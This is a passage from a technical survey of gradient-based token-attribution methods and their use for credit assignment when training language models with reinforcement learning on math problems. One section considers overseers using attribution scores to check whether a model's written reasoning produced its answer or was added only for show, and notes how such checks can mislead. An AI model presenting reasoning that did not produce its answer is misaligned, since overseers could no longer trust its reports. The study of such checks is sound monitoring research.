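In 11 of the 20 cases, the gradient did worse than chance. Basu and Chakraborty found that in such cases it tended to give high scores to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", and low scores to words that showed the reviewer's opinion, such as "gorgeous". Yet the same kind of score was almost perfect for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI. A researcher could not use the table to predict how well gradients will work for a new model and task.

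Attention weights had a higher win rate than gradients in 18 of the 20 cases, which counts against the argument that gradients are the more reliable guide to influence. However, attention's advantage depended on the test. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unselected tokens with words from other examples instead of deleting them, attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient's stayed at about 83%.

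These results are a reason to be cautious about gradient scores, but they don't show that the scores fail on reasoning. The tokens came from texts the models were classifying, not from solutions the models had written. Deleting 80% of a text is also a much larger change than masking one token, and a score can be right about each token separately but wrong about which set of tokens preserves the prediction.

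### Relevant text in long prompts

Rollouts can be thousands of tokens long, which gives a score many more chances to be wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025) by hiding a sentence with a made-up password in a long, unrelated text and asking the model for the password. They then measured the share of the total score that went to the relevant parts of the prompt: the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question.

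With 1,000 tokens of context, the relevant parts made up 7.5% of the prompt for Llama 2 7B. Gradient × input gave them 12.2% of the total score, and the gradient norm gave them 11.5%. Under gradient × input, the average relevant token scored only about 1.7 times as high as the average irrelevant one. With 4,000 tokens, the relevant parts made up 1.88% of the prompt and got 1.68% of the score, less than if every token had scored the same. On two other models, even with 10,000 tokens, gradient × input gave the relevant parts more than equal scoring would have, but less than 2% of the total.

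The rankings were much better than one would expect from these shares. In another experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long prompts and had models answer questions about what was left. When they used gradient × input to remove half of the tokens, Qwen3-14B answered 79.3% of questions correctly, compared with 45.5% when all tokens had equal scores and the choice was arbitrary. When they removed 90%, it answered 41.2% correctly, compared with 3.6%.

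Both results can be true because thousands of small scores on irrelevant tokens can add up to most of the total, even if the relevant tokens rank near the top. Training methods that divide a fixed reward in proportion to the scores would then give most of it to irrelevant tokens. Methods that depend more on rank would be less affected. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' method produces better scores by searching for the changes in attention that make the output most likely, but it requires a separate optimisation for every example. With it, Qwen3-14B still answered 65.1% of questions after losing 90% of the tokens.

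The password test assumes that the unrelated text has no influence on the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't check this by deleting the text token by token. Removing part of it might change the model's confidence slightly, in which case a small score for those tokens would be correct. The test also covers only whether a score can find a fact in a prompt, which is easier to define than the influence of a step in a proof.

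### Why better accuracy is weak evidence

Better benchmark results from a policy trained with gradient scores do not prove that the scores identified influential tokens. The OAR results do seem to support that conclusion, since OAR-P, OAR-G, entropy and random weights rank in the same order for recall and for average accuracy after training. Two unrelated rankings of four methods would match only one time in 24. But the methods also differ in how they turn scores into weights, and accuracy differences of under a point may not recur in a repeat run.

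Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to influence. For example, GRAIL's fixed weight on answer tokens and Grad2Reward's forward sum might each raise it on their own. Even a perfect measure of influence won't improve training if the influential tokens aren't the ones that need more credit.

Controls can rule out some of these explanations. Neither Li and colleagues nor Khandoga and colleagues found a clear gain from random weights, so unequal weights alone aren't enough. Hu and colleagues found a 17-point drop after shuffling DATC's weights, which shows that it mattered where DATC put them.

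Shuffling the weights among tokens doesn't show why the original placement worked. Suppose a method doubled the weight of every digit and arithmetic operator. Shuffling would move the extra weight to words such as "the", and accuracy might fall, even though the method had measured nothing about any particular solution. Influence scores do favour such tokens. When MIST kept half of the tokens in GSM8K solutions, it kept 75% of the numbers and 66% of the mathematical operators. A better control would swap weights only between tokens of the same type, at similar positions and with similar probabilities. If accuracy still fell, the scores would have to contain information about individual tokens beyond those properties.

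Basu and Chakraborty found that scores that looked right to a person were no more likely to reflect what the model had used. They compared win rates with how well the selected tokens matched those that people had marked as important. Across about 400 examples for each of three models, the absolute correlation was below 0.04. Li and colleagues show that OAR-P gives high scores to numbers, operators and key algebraic terms in the cookie problem. Those scores look sensible, but that doesn't establish that the model relied on those tokens.

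### Checking whether reasoning carries the answer

If gradient scores were accurate, they could also help people who oversee a model check whether its written reasoning led to its answer or was added for show. They could compute gradient scores for the answer and compare those of the reasoning with those of the question. If the reasoning scored close to zero, the model might have worked out the answer without it.

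None of the tests above validates gradients for this purpose, and the scores can mislead in two ways. Reasoning can score low because a later line repeats its result, even if the model could not have written that line without the reasoning. It can also score high because the model copied the answer from the last line of the reasoning, even if the earlier steps contributed nothing.

Tests that remove whole steps can mislead in a similar way. Basu and Chakraborty examined the reasoning of ten large models on six tasks, without using gradients. A conventional test counts a set of steps as important if removing it greatly changes the answer. They compared this with a second test, which checks whether removing those steps has more effect than removing random sets of steps. The two tests disagreed in 44% of 120 comparisons, and in 92% of those disagreements only the conventional test was positive.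 For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, removing the steps being tested produced a score of 0.95 out of 1, but this was higher than the score for only 19% of random removals. A gradient score would have to pass the same comparison with random sets before anyone could use it to judge whether a model's reasoning was genuine.

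## Why gradient scores can misjudge a token

A gradient score is wrong when a small change to a token affects the model's answer differently than removing the token does. Researchers have identified many of the causes while studying a closely related problem, how to find the internal parts of a model that produce a given output.

### The same estimate inside the network

Activation patching directly tests how much an internal part of a model affects its answer. Suppose a model completes "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". A researcher runs the model again on a prompt about Beijing, copies one neuron's output from the second run into the first, and records how much less likely "Spain" becomes. Each neuron at each position needs its own forward pass. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such tests for a 70-billion-parameter model and a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

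Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these results from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the gradient at each neuron by the difference between the neuron's outputs on the two prompts. The training methods use the same first-order formula, with a token embedding in place of the neuron's output and a baseline in place of the output from the other prompt.

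The gradient estimate is probably less accurate for tokens than for neurons. A token's embedding is the whole vector at its position when it enters the network, while a neuron contributes only a small part of the vector at one position. Nanda expected the estimate to do worse on larger parts because larger changes have more nonlinear effects. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) also states that attribution patching is known to do particularly badly on the full vector at a position.

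### Saturation

Suppose the log-probability of an answer depends on a single input:

$$f(a) = \log \sigma(10a - 1)$$

At $a = 1$, the answer's probability is 0.9999. The slope is 10 × 0.00012, so gradient × input is about 0.001. Setting the input to zero lowers the probability to 0.27, which reduces the log-probability by 1.3, more than 1,000 times the estimate. The output is saturated, meaning it is so close to its limit that small changes to the input barely affect it.

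The same thing happens to any answer token of which the model is nearly certain. If $p$ is the token's probability and $z_v$ is the score that the softmax function converts into the probability of token $v$, then

$$\nabla \log p = (1 - p)\left(\nabla z_{\text{answer}} - \sum_{v \ne \text{answer}} \frac{p_v}{1 - p}\, \nabla z_v\right)$$

The factor $1 - p$ multiplies the gradient at every earlier token. The model usually states the answer in its reasoning before writing it in the box, so $p$ is often close to 1. If the expression in brackets stays the same, raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.9999 makes every gradient 1,000 times smaller.

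For an answer of one token, this factor doesn't change the ranking, and GRAIL's standardisation removes it almost entirely. But saturation can also make the true effects look more equal than they are. Suppose the example has a second, weaker input, so that $f(a, b) = \log \sigma(10a + b - 2)$, and both inputs equal 1. Gradient × input scores $a$ ten times as high as $b$, but removing $a$ lowers the log-probability about 6,200 times as much as removing $b$ does.

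Answers with several tokens cause a different problem, because each answer token has its own factor, equal to one minus the token's probability. Suppose the answer is one half, which the model could write as a fraction or as 0.5. It gives probability 0.6 to the token that starts the fraction, then 0.9999 to each token that completes it. The factor is 0.4 for the first token and 0.0001 for each of the others. GRAIL adds up the log-probabilities of the answer tokens before differentiating, so its scores would mostly measure each input token's influence on the choice of a fraction over a decimal.

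Rounding can reduce an already small gradient to zero. Pala and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a number format in which the values just below 1 are 0.004 apart, so a probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1 and the gradient becomes exactly zero. Training software often avoids this by computing the final probabilities in a more precise format, but Pala and colleagues don't say whether theirs did.

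Saturation inside the network is a bigger problem because it affects only some tokens. When only one position changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of the gap between its score and those of the other positions. With a gap of 7, the weight is 0.999 and the slope is 0.0009. If different text at that position would change the gap to −7, the weight would fall from 0.999 to 0.001, but extrapolating from the slope gives a drop of only 0.013.

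Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching, a gradient-based method, with true effects in a 12-billion-parameter model. Many of the influential parts that the method missed were queries and keys, the vectors from which a model computes its attention scores. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. The correction is possible because queries and keys feed directly into a softmax, but a token embedding affects the attention weights in every layer, so the correction doesn't carry over to input gradients in any simple way.

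### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients is the standard remedy for saturation. It moves all the embeddings $E$ in a straight line from their baselines $E_\varnothing$ to their actual values and averages each token's gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (e_t - e_\varnothing) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_t} f\big(E_\varnothing + \alpha(E - E_\varnothing)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Researchers replace the integral with an average over $S$ points. In the one-input example, ten evenly spaced points give 1.30, compared with a true effect of 1.31. With enough points, the token scores add up to the difference in output between the real text and the baseline.

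Each point needs a forward and a backward pass. Ten points and eight rollouts therefore take 80 of each per question, compared with the 8,000 forward passes that masking needs for rollouts of 1,000 tokens. But Pala and colleagues think this method still takes too much computation for reinforcement learning. If each extra backward pass slowed training as much as GRAIL's single one does, ten extra passes would make training take about six or seven times as long as with GRPO.

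The benefit varies by task. *EAP-GP* (2025) uses gradients to find a small set of connections inside a model that can do a task without the rest. On a task about countries and their capitals, keeping 0.8% of the connections gave a score of 44% with plain gradients, 75% with integrated gradients, and 83% with a path designed to avoid saturated regions. On a task about people's names, the three scores were 56%, 60% and 61%.

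Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, compared integrated gradients with gradient × input on input tokens, using seven models and six datasets of texts to classify or check. One measure was comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's prediction falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed. Integrated gradients scored higher in 26 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, lower in 13 and the same in three. Its average was 0.41, against 0.35 for gradient × input. For the smallest Qwen model, however, integrated gradients scored close to zero on five of the six datasets. One possible reason is that the points on the path are mixtures of real embeddings and baselines, which do not occur in training, so the model's gradients there may reveal little about how it handles real text.

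### When one of two tokens is enough

Suppose a solution states "x = 64" and later "the answer is 64", and either line is enough for the model to give the right answer. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the corresponding line is present and 0 when it is missing:

$$f(a, b) = \log \sigma\big(10(a + b - ab) - 1\big)$$

The expression $a + b - ab$ equals 1 if either line is present. When both are present, its slopes with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $1 - b = 0$ and $1 - a = 0$. Both lines therefore score zero, even though removing both lowers the log-probability by 1.3.

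A masking test also gives both lines zero, so the gradient correctly predicts the test's result. The error comes from testing one token at a time. Edin and colleagues compare this to an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would be fatal. Stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time would suggest that neither caused the death.

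They found a version of this problem in attention itself. Suppose a model attends to three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the information at those positions is 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If a researcher blocks attention to the first position, the softmax moves its weight to the second, and the output is still 1. In general, the derivative of the output $z$ with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

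$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

where $s_j$ is the attention weight and $g_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. If the positions that receive attention contain the same information, every difference $g_j - g_k$ is zero. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found cases in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

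Repeated tokens don't always get a score of zero, because the gradient can also reach a token through the information that attention copies from it. In the example, a small increase in the information at the first position raises the output by half as much, so the position still gets a score of 0.5 by this route. How much repetition lowers a token's score depends on the model.

Integrated gradients helps here if it moves all the tokens from the baseline together. Along the way, neither line is fully present, so each one still affects the answer. In the "x = 64" example, each line gets 0.66, half of the total. Moving one line while the other stays in place would still give it zero.

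### When both tokens are necessary

Suppose that two tokens help only if both are present, so that $f(a, b) = ab$. When both equal 1, each has a slope of 1 and a score of 1. Removing either token lowers the output by 1, so each score matches the masking test. But the scores add up to 2, even though removing both tokens lowers the output by only 1.

Pala and colleagues say that GRAIL doesn't account for tokens that become critical only in combination with others. In this simple case, the gradient detects such tokens but counts their shared effect twice. If a third token contributes 1 on its own, so that $f = ab + c$, all three tokens score 1. Dividing the credit in proportion to these scores would give the pair two-thirds of it, although the pair and the third token contribute equally.

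Double counting also occurs within single tokens, because a transformer often multiplies two quantities that depend on the same vector. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input of 3 that the model multiplies by 4 to get a query of 12 and by 5 to get a key of 15. The product of the query and key is 180, so setting the input to zero lowers it by 180. Gradient × input gives 360, because it adds the effect through the query (180) to the effect through the key (also 180).

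Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) changes the backward pass in three ways. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two values that both depend on the input. It treats the scaling factors of normalisation layers as constants, so that the remaining inputs don't seem to make up for a missing one. It also flattens the attention weights during the backward pass to counter attention self-repair, so that the derivative includes positions with different information.

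GIM's average comprehensiveness over the 42 combinations was 0.63, much better than integrated gradients' 0.41. When Edin and colleagues removed one change at a time for five of the models, average comprehensiveness fell by 0.30 without the halving, 0.12 without the constant scaling factors, and only 0.01 without the repair for attention. Double counting therefore seems to have caused much larger errors than attention self-repair in these tests, which used short prompts rather than long solutions that repeat their results.

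Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the halving is crude, because a quantity may affect one factor more than the other. They also chose the amount of flattening using one of the test models and two of the datasets. GIM needs no extra passes through the model, so GRAIL and OAR-G could use its rules with little extra computation, but scores that match deletion tests better wouldn't guarantee better training.

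### Positive and negative paths that cancel

A token can affect the answer through many paths in the network, and the backward pass adds up their contributions. When these contributions nearly cancel, a small error in one can cause a large error in the total. Suppose one path raises the answer's log-probability by 1.00 and another lowers it by 0.90, for a true net effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the second path by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

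Kramár and colleagues identified this kind of cancellation as the second main reason why attribution patching misses influential parts. Among the neurons it had underestimated most, the effects of two along the most direct path were 5 and 12 times their total effects, so later layers must have cancelled most of those effects. The typical ratio among neurons with such a path was 0.77.

AtP\* deals with cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. If the blocked layer carried one of the opposing contributions, the other is no longer cancelled and shows up in the score. The method then averages the absolute values of the scores from each blocked layer. This takes one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if it reuses some results. A model with 36 layers needs 18 to 36 backward passes, more than integrated gradients needs with ten points.

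GRAIL's score prevents positive and negative entries of a token's vector from cancelling each other. Effects along different paths can still cancel, though, because the chain rule sums them to produce each entry.

Cancellation may be less of a problem over a whole training run than in one rollout. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation depends on the prompt and that averaging over many prompts reduces the benefit of their correction for it. If it affects different tokens in different rollouts, it adds noise to training but doesn't consistently give the same kind of token too little credit.

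### Large jumps between embeddings

Even without saturation, the slope at one embedding may not predict the output at another. Suppose a digit's embedding is a single number $x$, the actual digit is at 0, an alternative is at 1, and the output is $-2(x - 0.1)^2$. The slope at 0 is 0.4, so the gradient predicts that switching to the alternative will raise the output by 0.4. The switch actually lowers the output by 1.6, because the slope becomes negative once $x$ passes 0.1.

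Zhao and colleagues derive a limit on this kind of error when a researcher sets a token's internal state $h$ to zero:

$$|\text{error}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, \beta\, \|h\|^2$$

where $\beta$ is the largest curvature between the state and zero. Doubling the length of the jump can therefore quadruple the error.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose adding a curvature term to the estimate. If $\delta$ is the jump, $g$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, the change in the output is approximately

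$$g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

For long jumps, they divide $\delta$ into several steps and apply the formula at each one. The table shows the methods' results on the saturated example, $\log \sigma(10a - 1)$.

| Method | Estimated fall in log-probability | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.0012 | 1 backward |
| With the curvature term | 0.0074 | 2 backward |
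| With the curvature term, in five steps | 1.15 | 10 backward |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 1.30 | 10 backward |
| Setting the input to zero | 1.31 | 1 forward |

The curvature term alone hardly improves the estimate, because the curvature at the starting point is also tiny. But the term is five times as large as the first estimate, which is a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang use the ratio of the term to the estimate as a reliability score. In a small Pythia model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

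The corrections were tested on attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Errors were averaged over the five most influential heads and expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. On a task about people's names, five steps reduced the error from 18.1% to 3.0% for GPT-2 and from 19.8% to 3.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For the small Pythia model, a single curvature term raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. On factual recall with the Llama model, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

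Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network's later layers. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates using only the component's own curvature made them worse. A token's embedding alone probably isn't enough to predict the errors in its score either.

Each token needs its own curvature term, and computing one takes a forward pass and two backward passes. Masking the token takes only one forward pass and gives the exact effect. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes a way to estimate all the terms together by shifting every component at once, each forwards or backwards at random, and averaging over several draws. The estimate is correct on average, but interactions between components make each draw noisy.

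Normalisation layers add a problem when the baseline is zero. Most current models rescale each token's vector to a standard length before every layer. If the output depended only on an embedding's direction, shrinking the embedding would change nothing until it reached zero. The slope along that line would be zero, so the signed dot product would be too, however much the token mattered. Real models also pass the unscaled embedding on to later layers, so the dot product doesn't vanish completely. The normalisation problem could partly explain why a padding token worked better than a zero vector in P2T.

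Normalisation doesn't seem to explain attribution patching's errors in general. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares the original GPT-2 Small with two fine-tuned versions, one with normalisation layers and one without, and finds attribution patching about equally inaccurate in all three. But normalisation matters more for gradient × input, which estimates the effect of shrinking a vector to zero, while attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing it with another real vector.

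### Position, punctuation and length

Some tokens score high for reasons that have little to do with their meaning, such as being close to the answer or the start of the text. In many models, the first token attracts a lot of attention because attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere. Masking that token can disrupt the model even if its content is irrelevant. In reinforcement learning, the first token is normally part of the prompt, which gets no credit, but punctuation inside a solution may attract attention in a similar way.

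In tests with a password hidden in a long text, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that scoring methods favoured sentence and paragraph breaks and common words such as "the". Their example comes from an attention-based method, so it isn't direct evidence about gradients. Gradient scores did work poorly when the password had several tokens, as many math answers do. With Llama 2 7B and 1,000 tokens of context, gradient × input gave the relevant parts of the prompt 8.7% of the total score, barely more than they would have received if every token had scored equally.

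A high score due to position can be accurate, because position can influence the answer. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords in one text, models consistently gave the first, whatever it was. Such scores are still a problem for training, because a token doesn't deserve more credit for coming first.

Researchers can check for such effects by replacing the model's weights with random numbers and computing the scores again. An untrained network can't do math, so any pattern that remains must come from the network's structure. The U-shaped profile in GRAIL's token weights fails this check, since Chowdhury found the same shape in a model with random weights. Differences between neighbouring tokens might still pass. Researchers could test this by comparing how tokens rank within short stretches of a solution before and after randomising the model's weights.

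Embedding length can distort scores too. If a model depends only on an embedding's direction, doubling the embedding's length halves its gradient, because the same step turns the vector half as much. The gradient norm would then give higher scores to tokens with short embeddings even when they have no more influence on the answer. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding cancels this effect, which is another reason to prefer GRAIL's score to the plain norm.

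### What no score can do

A better scoring formula can't remove every error. Two models can have the same output and gradients on a text, but masking a token can change their outputs differently. Any score computed only from that output and its gradients must be the same for both models, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

Integrated gradients evaluates the gradient at more points but has a similar limit. If either of two tokens is enough, the output is $a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 when their tokens are present and 0 when they are masked. If both tokens are necessary, the output is $ab$. Integrated gradients gives each token a score of 0.5 in both cases, even though masking one token lowers the output by 0 in the first case and by 1 in the second.

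Two properties that researchers want scores to have also conflict. Each score should equal the effect of removing that token, and the scores should add up to the effect of removing all the tokens. When either of two tokens is enough, the separate effects add up to 0, and when both are necessary, they add up to 2. Removing both tokens has an effect of 1 in each case. No method can satisfy both requirements, however much computation it uses, so the designer of a training method has to choose between them. A meaningful total is more useful for methods that divide up a reward than for methods that reweight the advantage, which don't need one.

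### Testing only the top tokens

Masking the tokens with the highest gradient scores can correct many of these errors. Kramár and colleagues recommend a similar approach for a model's internal parts, ranking them by gradient and then testing them directly from the top of the list. For a rollout of 1,000 tokens, masking the top 20 one at a time takes 20 forward passes, instead of 1,000 to mask every token. This shows which of the 20 scored too high, but it misses influential tokens that scored too low to be tested.

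One can check for missed tokens by masking random groups of the remaining ones. If the output changes little whichever group is masked, those tokens are unlikely to have large effects. Kramár and colleagues use this test to calculate a statistical upper limit on the largest missed effect, although effects that cancel or overlap within a group can make the test's results misleading.

The tests can also improve the scores of untested tokens. In Guided-AP, Zhang, Zheng and Wang divide the components into eight groups by estimated effect and test a few from each. They add the median error from these tests to the estimate for every untested component, then use the remaining tests on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 tests per layer on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to test only the components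 with the largest estimates. Sampling from every group matters, because a correction calculated only from the components with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Adding the same number to every untested score doesn't change their order, so it would help a training method that depends on the size of the scores more than one that depends on their ranking. This correction also assumes that most errors have the same sign, which a researcher would need to check for tokens in long solutions.

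None of the gradient methods described so far, from OAR-G to DATC, masks its highest-scoring tokens during training to check their influence. Khandoga and colleagues' method comes closest. It masks only a few spans per rollout, but it chooses them with a text search. Choosing them by gradient would add about one backward pass and might help with code, where the method brought no gain.

Repeated results would still be missed, but a program could catch many of them by searching the solution for repeated numbers and masking all copies of each number together.

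## Whether influential tokens should receive more credit

The argument for influence weighting is that a few tokens in each rollout determine the answer, and the updates to the rest are mostly noise. Moving credit from the rest to those few would then let a policy learn more from the same rollouts. This conclusion could be false even if the influence scores were perfect. The first premise has good support, but the second is only partly right. The conclusion also depends on a condition that the weights in OAR-G and GRAIL don't meet.

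### How few tokens decide the answer

Some tokens influence the answer more than others. In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) cut solutions to GSM8K problems at a random point, blocked attention to 20% of the earlier tokens and had the model write the rest again. They ranked the tokens by attention flow, a measure of how much of the information passing from the question to the answer goes through each token. Blocking the top 20% changed the answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for a random 20% and 14.9% for the bottom 20%.

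However, many of the top tokens were punctuation marks and line breaks. A full stop can influence the answer because the model gathers information about the sentence at that position. Masking the full stop disturbs this information, so a masking test can give it a high score, as can an input gradient. But the update acts on the policy's choice of token, so it has little to improve where hardly any other token would have made sense.

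He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, make this limit precise. They ask how far the probabilities of the next token would shift, on average, if one already knew whether the rollout would succeed. This quantity is the mutual information between the token and the outcome, and it can't exceed the token's entropy:

$$I(\text{token};\, \text{outcome} \mid \text{prefix}) \le H(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix})$$

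If the policy is nearly certain of the second 8 in 8 × 8, there is almost nothing to learn at that position, however much the answer depends on the 8. Low entropy can therefore rule a token out for credit, but high entropy doesn't show that a token deserves it. For example, entropy is high when the policy is split evenly between "Now" and "So", even though the choice has no bearing on the outcome.

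He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group of tokens at a time. With correct rollouts, training on low-entropy tokens took about 5.5 times as many steps to reach a given accuracy on the 2024 AIME as training on high-entropy tokens. With wrong rollouts, it took about 1.5 times as many. Some tokens are clearly more useful to train on than others, but this experiment selected tokens by the policy's uncertainty and didn't measure their influence.

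### How much of the rest is noise

Li and colleagues base the noise argument on their model of hidden token contributions, $a_1, \dots, a_T$, which add up to the rollout's advantage. The update to token $t$ is then

$$a_t \nabla \log \pi_t + \Big(\sum_{\tau \ne t} a_\tau\Big) \nabla \log \pi_t$$

The second term is called aliased credit because it comes from other tokens. Suppose 10 tokens out of 100 contribute independent random amounts of the same typical size, and the other 90 contribute nothing. If all the tokens have gradients of equal length in unrelated directions, 90% of the squared length of the update comes from the 90 tokens that contribute nothing. Setting their weights to zero would remove this noise without losing any of the signal. Each of the other ten updates would still include noise from the other nine contributing tokens.

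This calculation considers one rollout at a time, whereas GRPO combines many in each update. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues proposed that uniform credit already affects tokens differently when an update includes both correct and wrong rollouts. They compared each token's probability before and after a GRPO step and found that nearly half of the tokens had become less likely despite a positive advantage or more likely despite a negative one. The proportion of tokens that became more likely was very similar in correct and wrong rollouts. When they trained on correct rollouts alone, this pattern largely disappeared.

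The explanation is that tokens affect one another through the weights they share. If $g_j$ is the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability with respect to the weights, one step of size $\eta$ on $N$ tokens changes that log-probability by approximately

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \|g_j\|^2 + \sum_{k \ne j} A_k \, g_j \cdot g_k\Big)$$

The dot products are large mainly between occurrences of the same token in similar contexts. In the model's last layer, they are proportional to $(1 - p_j)(1 - p_k)$, where $p_j$ and $p_k$ are the probabilities of the two occurrences. This factor is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0001 when both are 0.99.

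In the group with two correct rollouts and six wrong ones, each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If "Now" appears once in every rollout in similar contexts, its advantages add up to zero. If the correct equation for the cookie problem appears in both correct rollouts and three of the wrong ones, its total is 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73, so training reinforces it. The bad multiplication appears only in wrong rollouts, so its total is negative. Uniform credit can therefore handle this example without token weights, as long as the same steps recur across rollouts.

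Cheng and colleagues call this the cancellation hypothesis. They tested it using token values measured by resampling. Tokens that GRPO made more likely had higher values than those it made less likely, whether they came from correct or wrong rollouts. The difference is small (they plot it in thousandths), so any one update only weakly separates high-value tokens from low-value ones. The difference grew when they used more rollouts.

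They also changed how GRPO forms its batches, without scoring any tokens. One change keeps all the rollouts for a question in the same update, and the other ensures that each update contains enough right and wrong rollouts. Together, the changes raised average accuracy on six math benchmarks from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9% to 36.1% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The first gain is partly due to a collapse in the GRPO run, but the gains are still as large as many reported for influence weighting.

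Cancellation can't help with a step that appears in only one rollout. If a wrong rollout contains an original and correct idea, the idea gets the full penalty. Token weights could help the most in such cases, but an influence score without a sign would often increase the penalty.

### Weights that bias the update

Reducing noise is useful only if the update still points in the right direction on average. Let $s$ be the text before a position, $a$ the token the policy chose there, $A$ the rollout's advantage and $w$ the weight. The expected update at that position is

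$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, w\, A\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \,\right]$$

If a token's weight $w$ depends only on the earlier text, it can be moved outside the expectation, so it changes the size of the expected update at that position but not its direction. A weight based on entropy meets this condition because the policy's uncertainty doesn't depend on which token it draws. An influence score depends on the chosen token and the text that follows it, so it can change the direction.

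Suppose a policy starts its solution with either L or R, and each leads to success half the time. The advantage is +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. Uniform credit gives both tokens an expected credit of zero, which is correct because neither is better. Now suppose that failed rollouts through L get a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 1. The expected credits are

$$L:\ \tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(2)(-0.5) = -0.25, \qquad R:\ \tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(-0.5) = 0$$

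Training therefore pushes the policy away from L for no reason. If $p$ is the probability of L, the expected change in L's logit is proportional to $-0.25\,p(1-p)$, which stays negative until $p$ reaches 0. More rollouts would make the estimate less noisy but wouldn't remove this push.

The bias can also favour the worse token. If L succeeds 60% of the time, R succeeds 50% of the time, and the policy chooses each half the time, the average reward is 0.55. With the same weights, the expected credit is −0.17 for L and −0.05 for R, so training makes L less likely even though it is the better token.

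Weighting successes and failures equally fixes the original example but not the general problem. Suppose a solution has started well, so that 80% of its continuations succeed, while the group's average is 50%. Two equally good next tokens each have an average advantage of +0.3, and under uniform credit these cancel, so training favours neither. If the more influential token has a weight of 2, its expected credit becomes +0.6, and training favours it just for being influential. After a bad start, training would make the same token less likely.

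GRAIL has this problem too, although Pala and colleagues call its update a valid policy gradient. Treating the weights as constants prevents the training step from differentiating through the scores, but it doesn't make the weights independent of the token or the later text, so the expected update generally isn't the gradient of expected reward. GRAIL performed best when it weighted only wrong rollouts, as in the example with L and R. If the correct equation in the cookie problem got a weight of 2.5 in the three wrong rollouts, its total would fall from +1.73 to −0.87, and training would start to suppress it.

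A biased update can still be better than an unbiased one when noise is the larger problem. GRAIL improved on GRPO with eight rollouts per question. But more rollouts reduce the noise and leave the bias unchanged, so influence weighting should help less as rollouts are added. Repeating the comparison with 8, 32 and 128 rollouts per question would test this.

### What accurate credit is worth

Sampling continuations avoids most of these problems because it measures a token's or step's total effect on success, including whether that effect is positive or negative. If credit based on this measurement barely improves training, an approximation to influence that takes less compute is unlikely to do much better. In November 2026, Singh, Chen and colleagues tested in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* whether such credit improves training, using 1,668 training runs on six models of up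 to 4 billion parameters. They divided each solution into six segments and sampled four continuations from each of the five boundaries between segments. Each segment's credit was the change in the estimated chance of success from its start to its end.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reward beat GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of the tokens generated. With the same number of generated tokens, GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With the same training time, GRPO finished 7.8 points ahead.

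Singh and colleagues also tried versions that needed less computation, including one with a single continuation per cut and two that reused samples. None of the four versions in their equal-time study beat GRPO, and the closest two trailed by 1.1 points.

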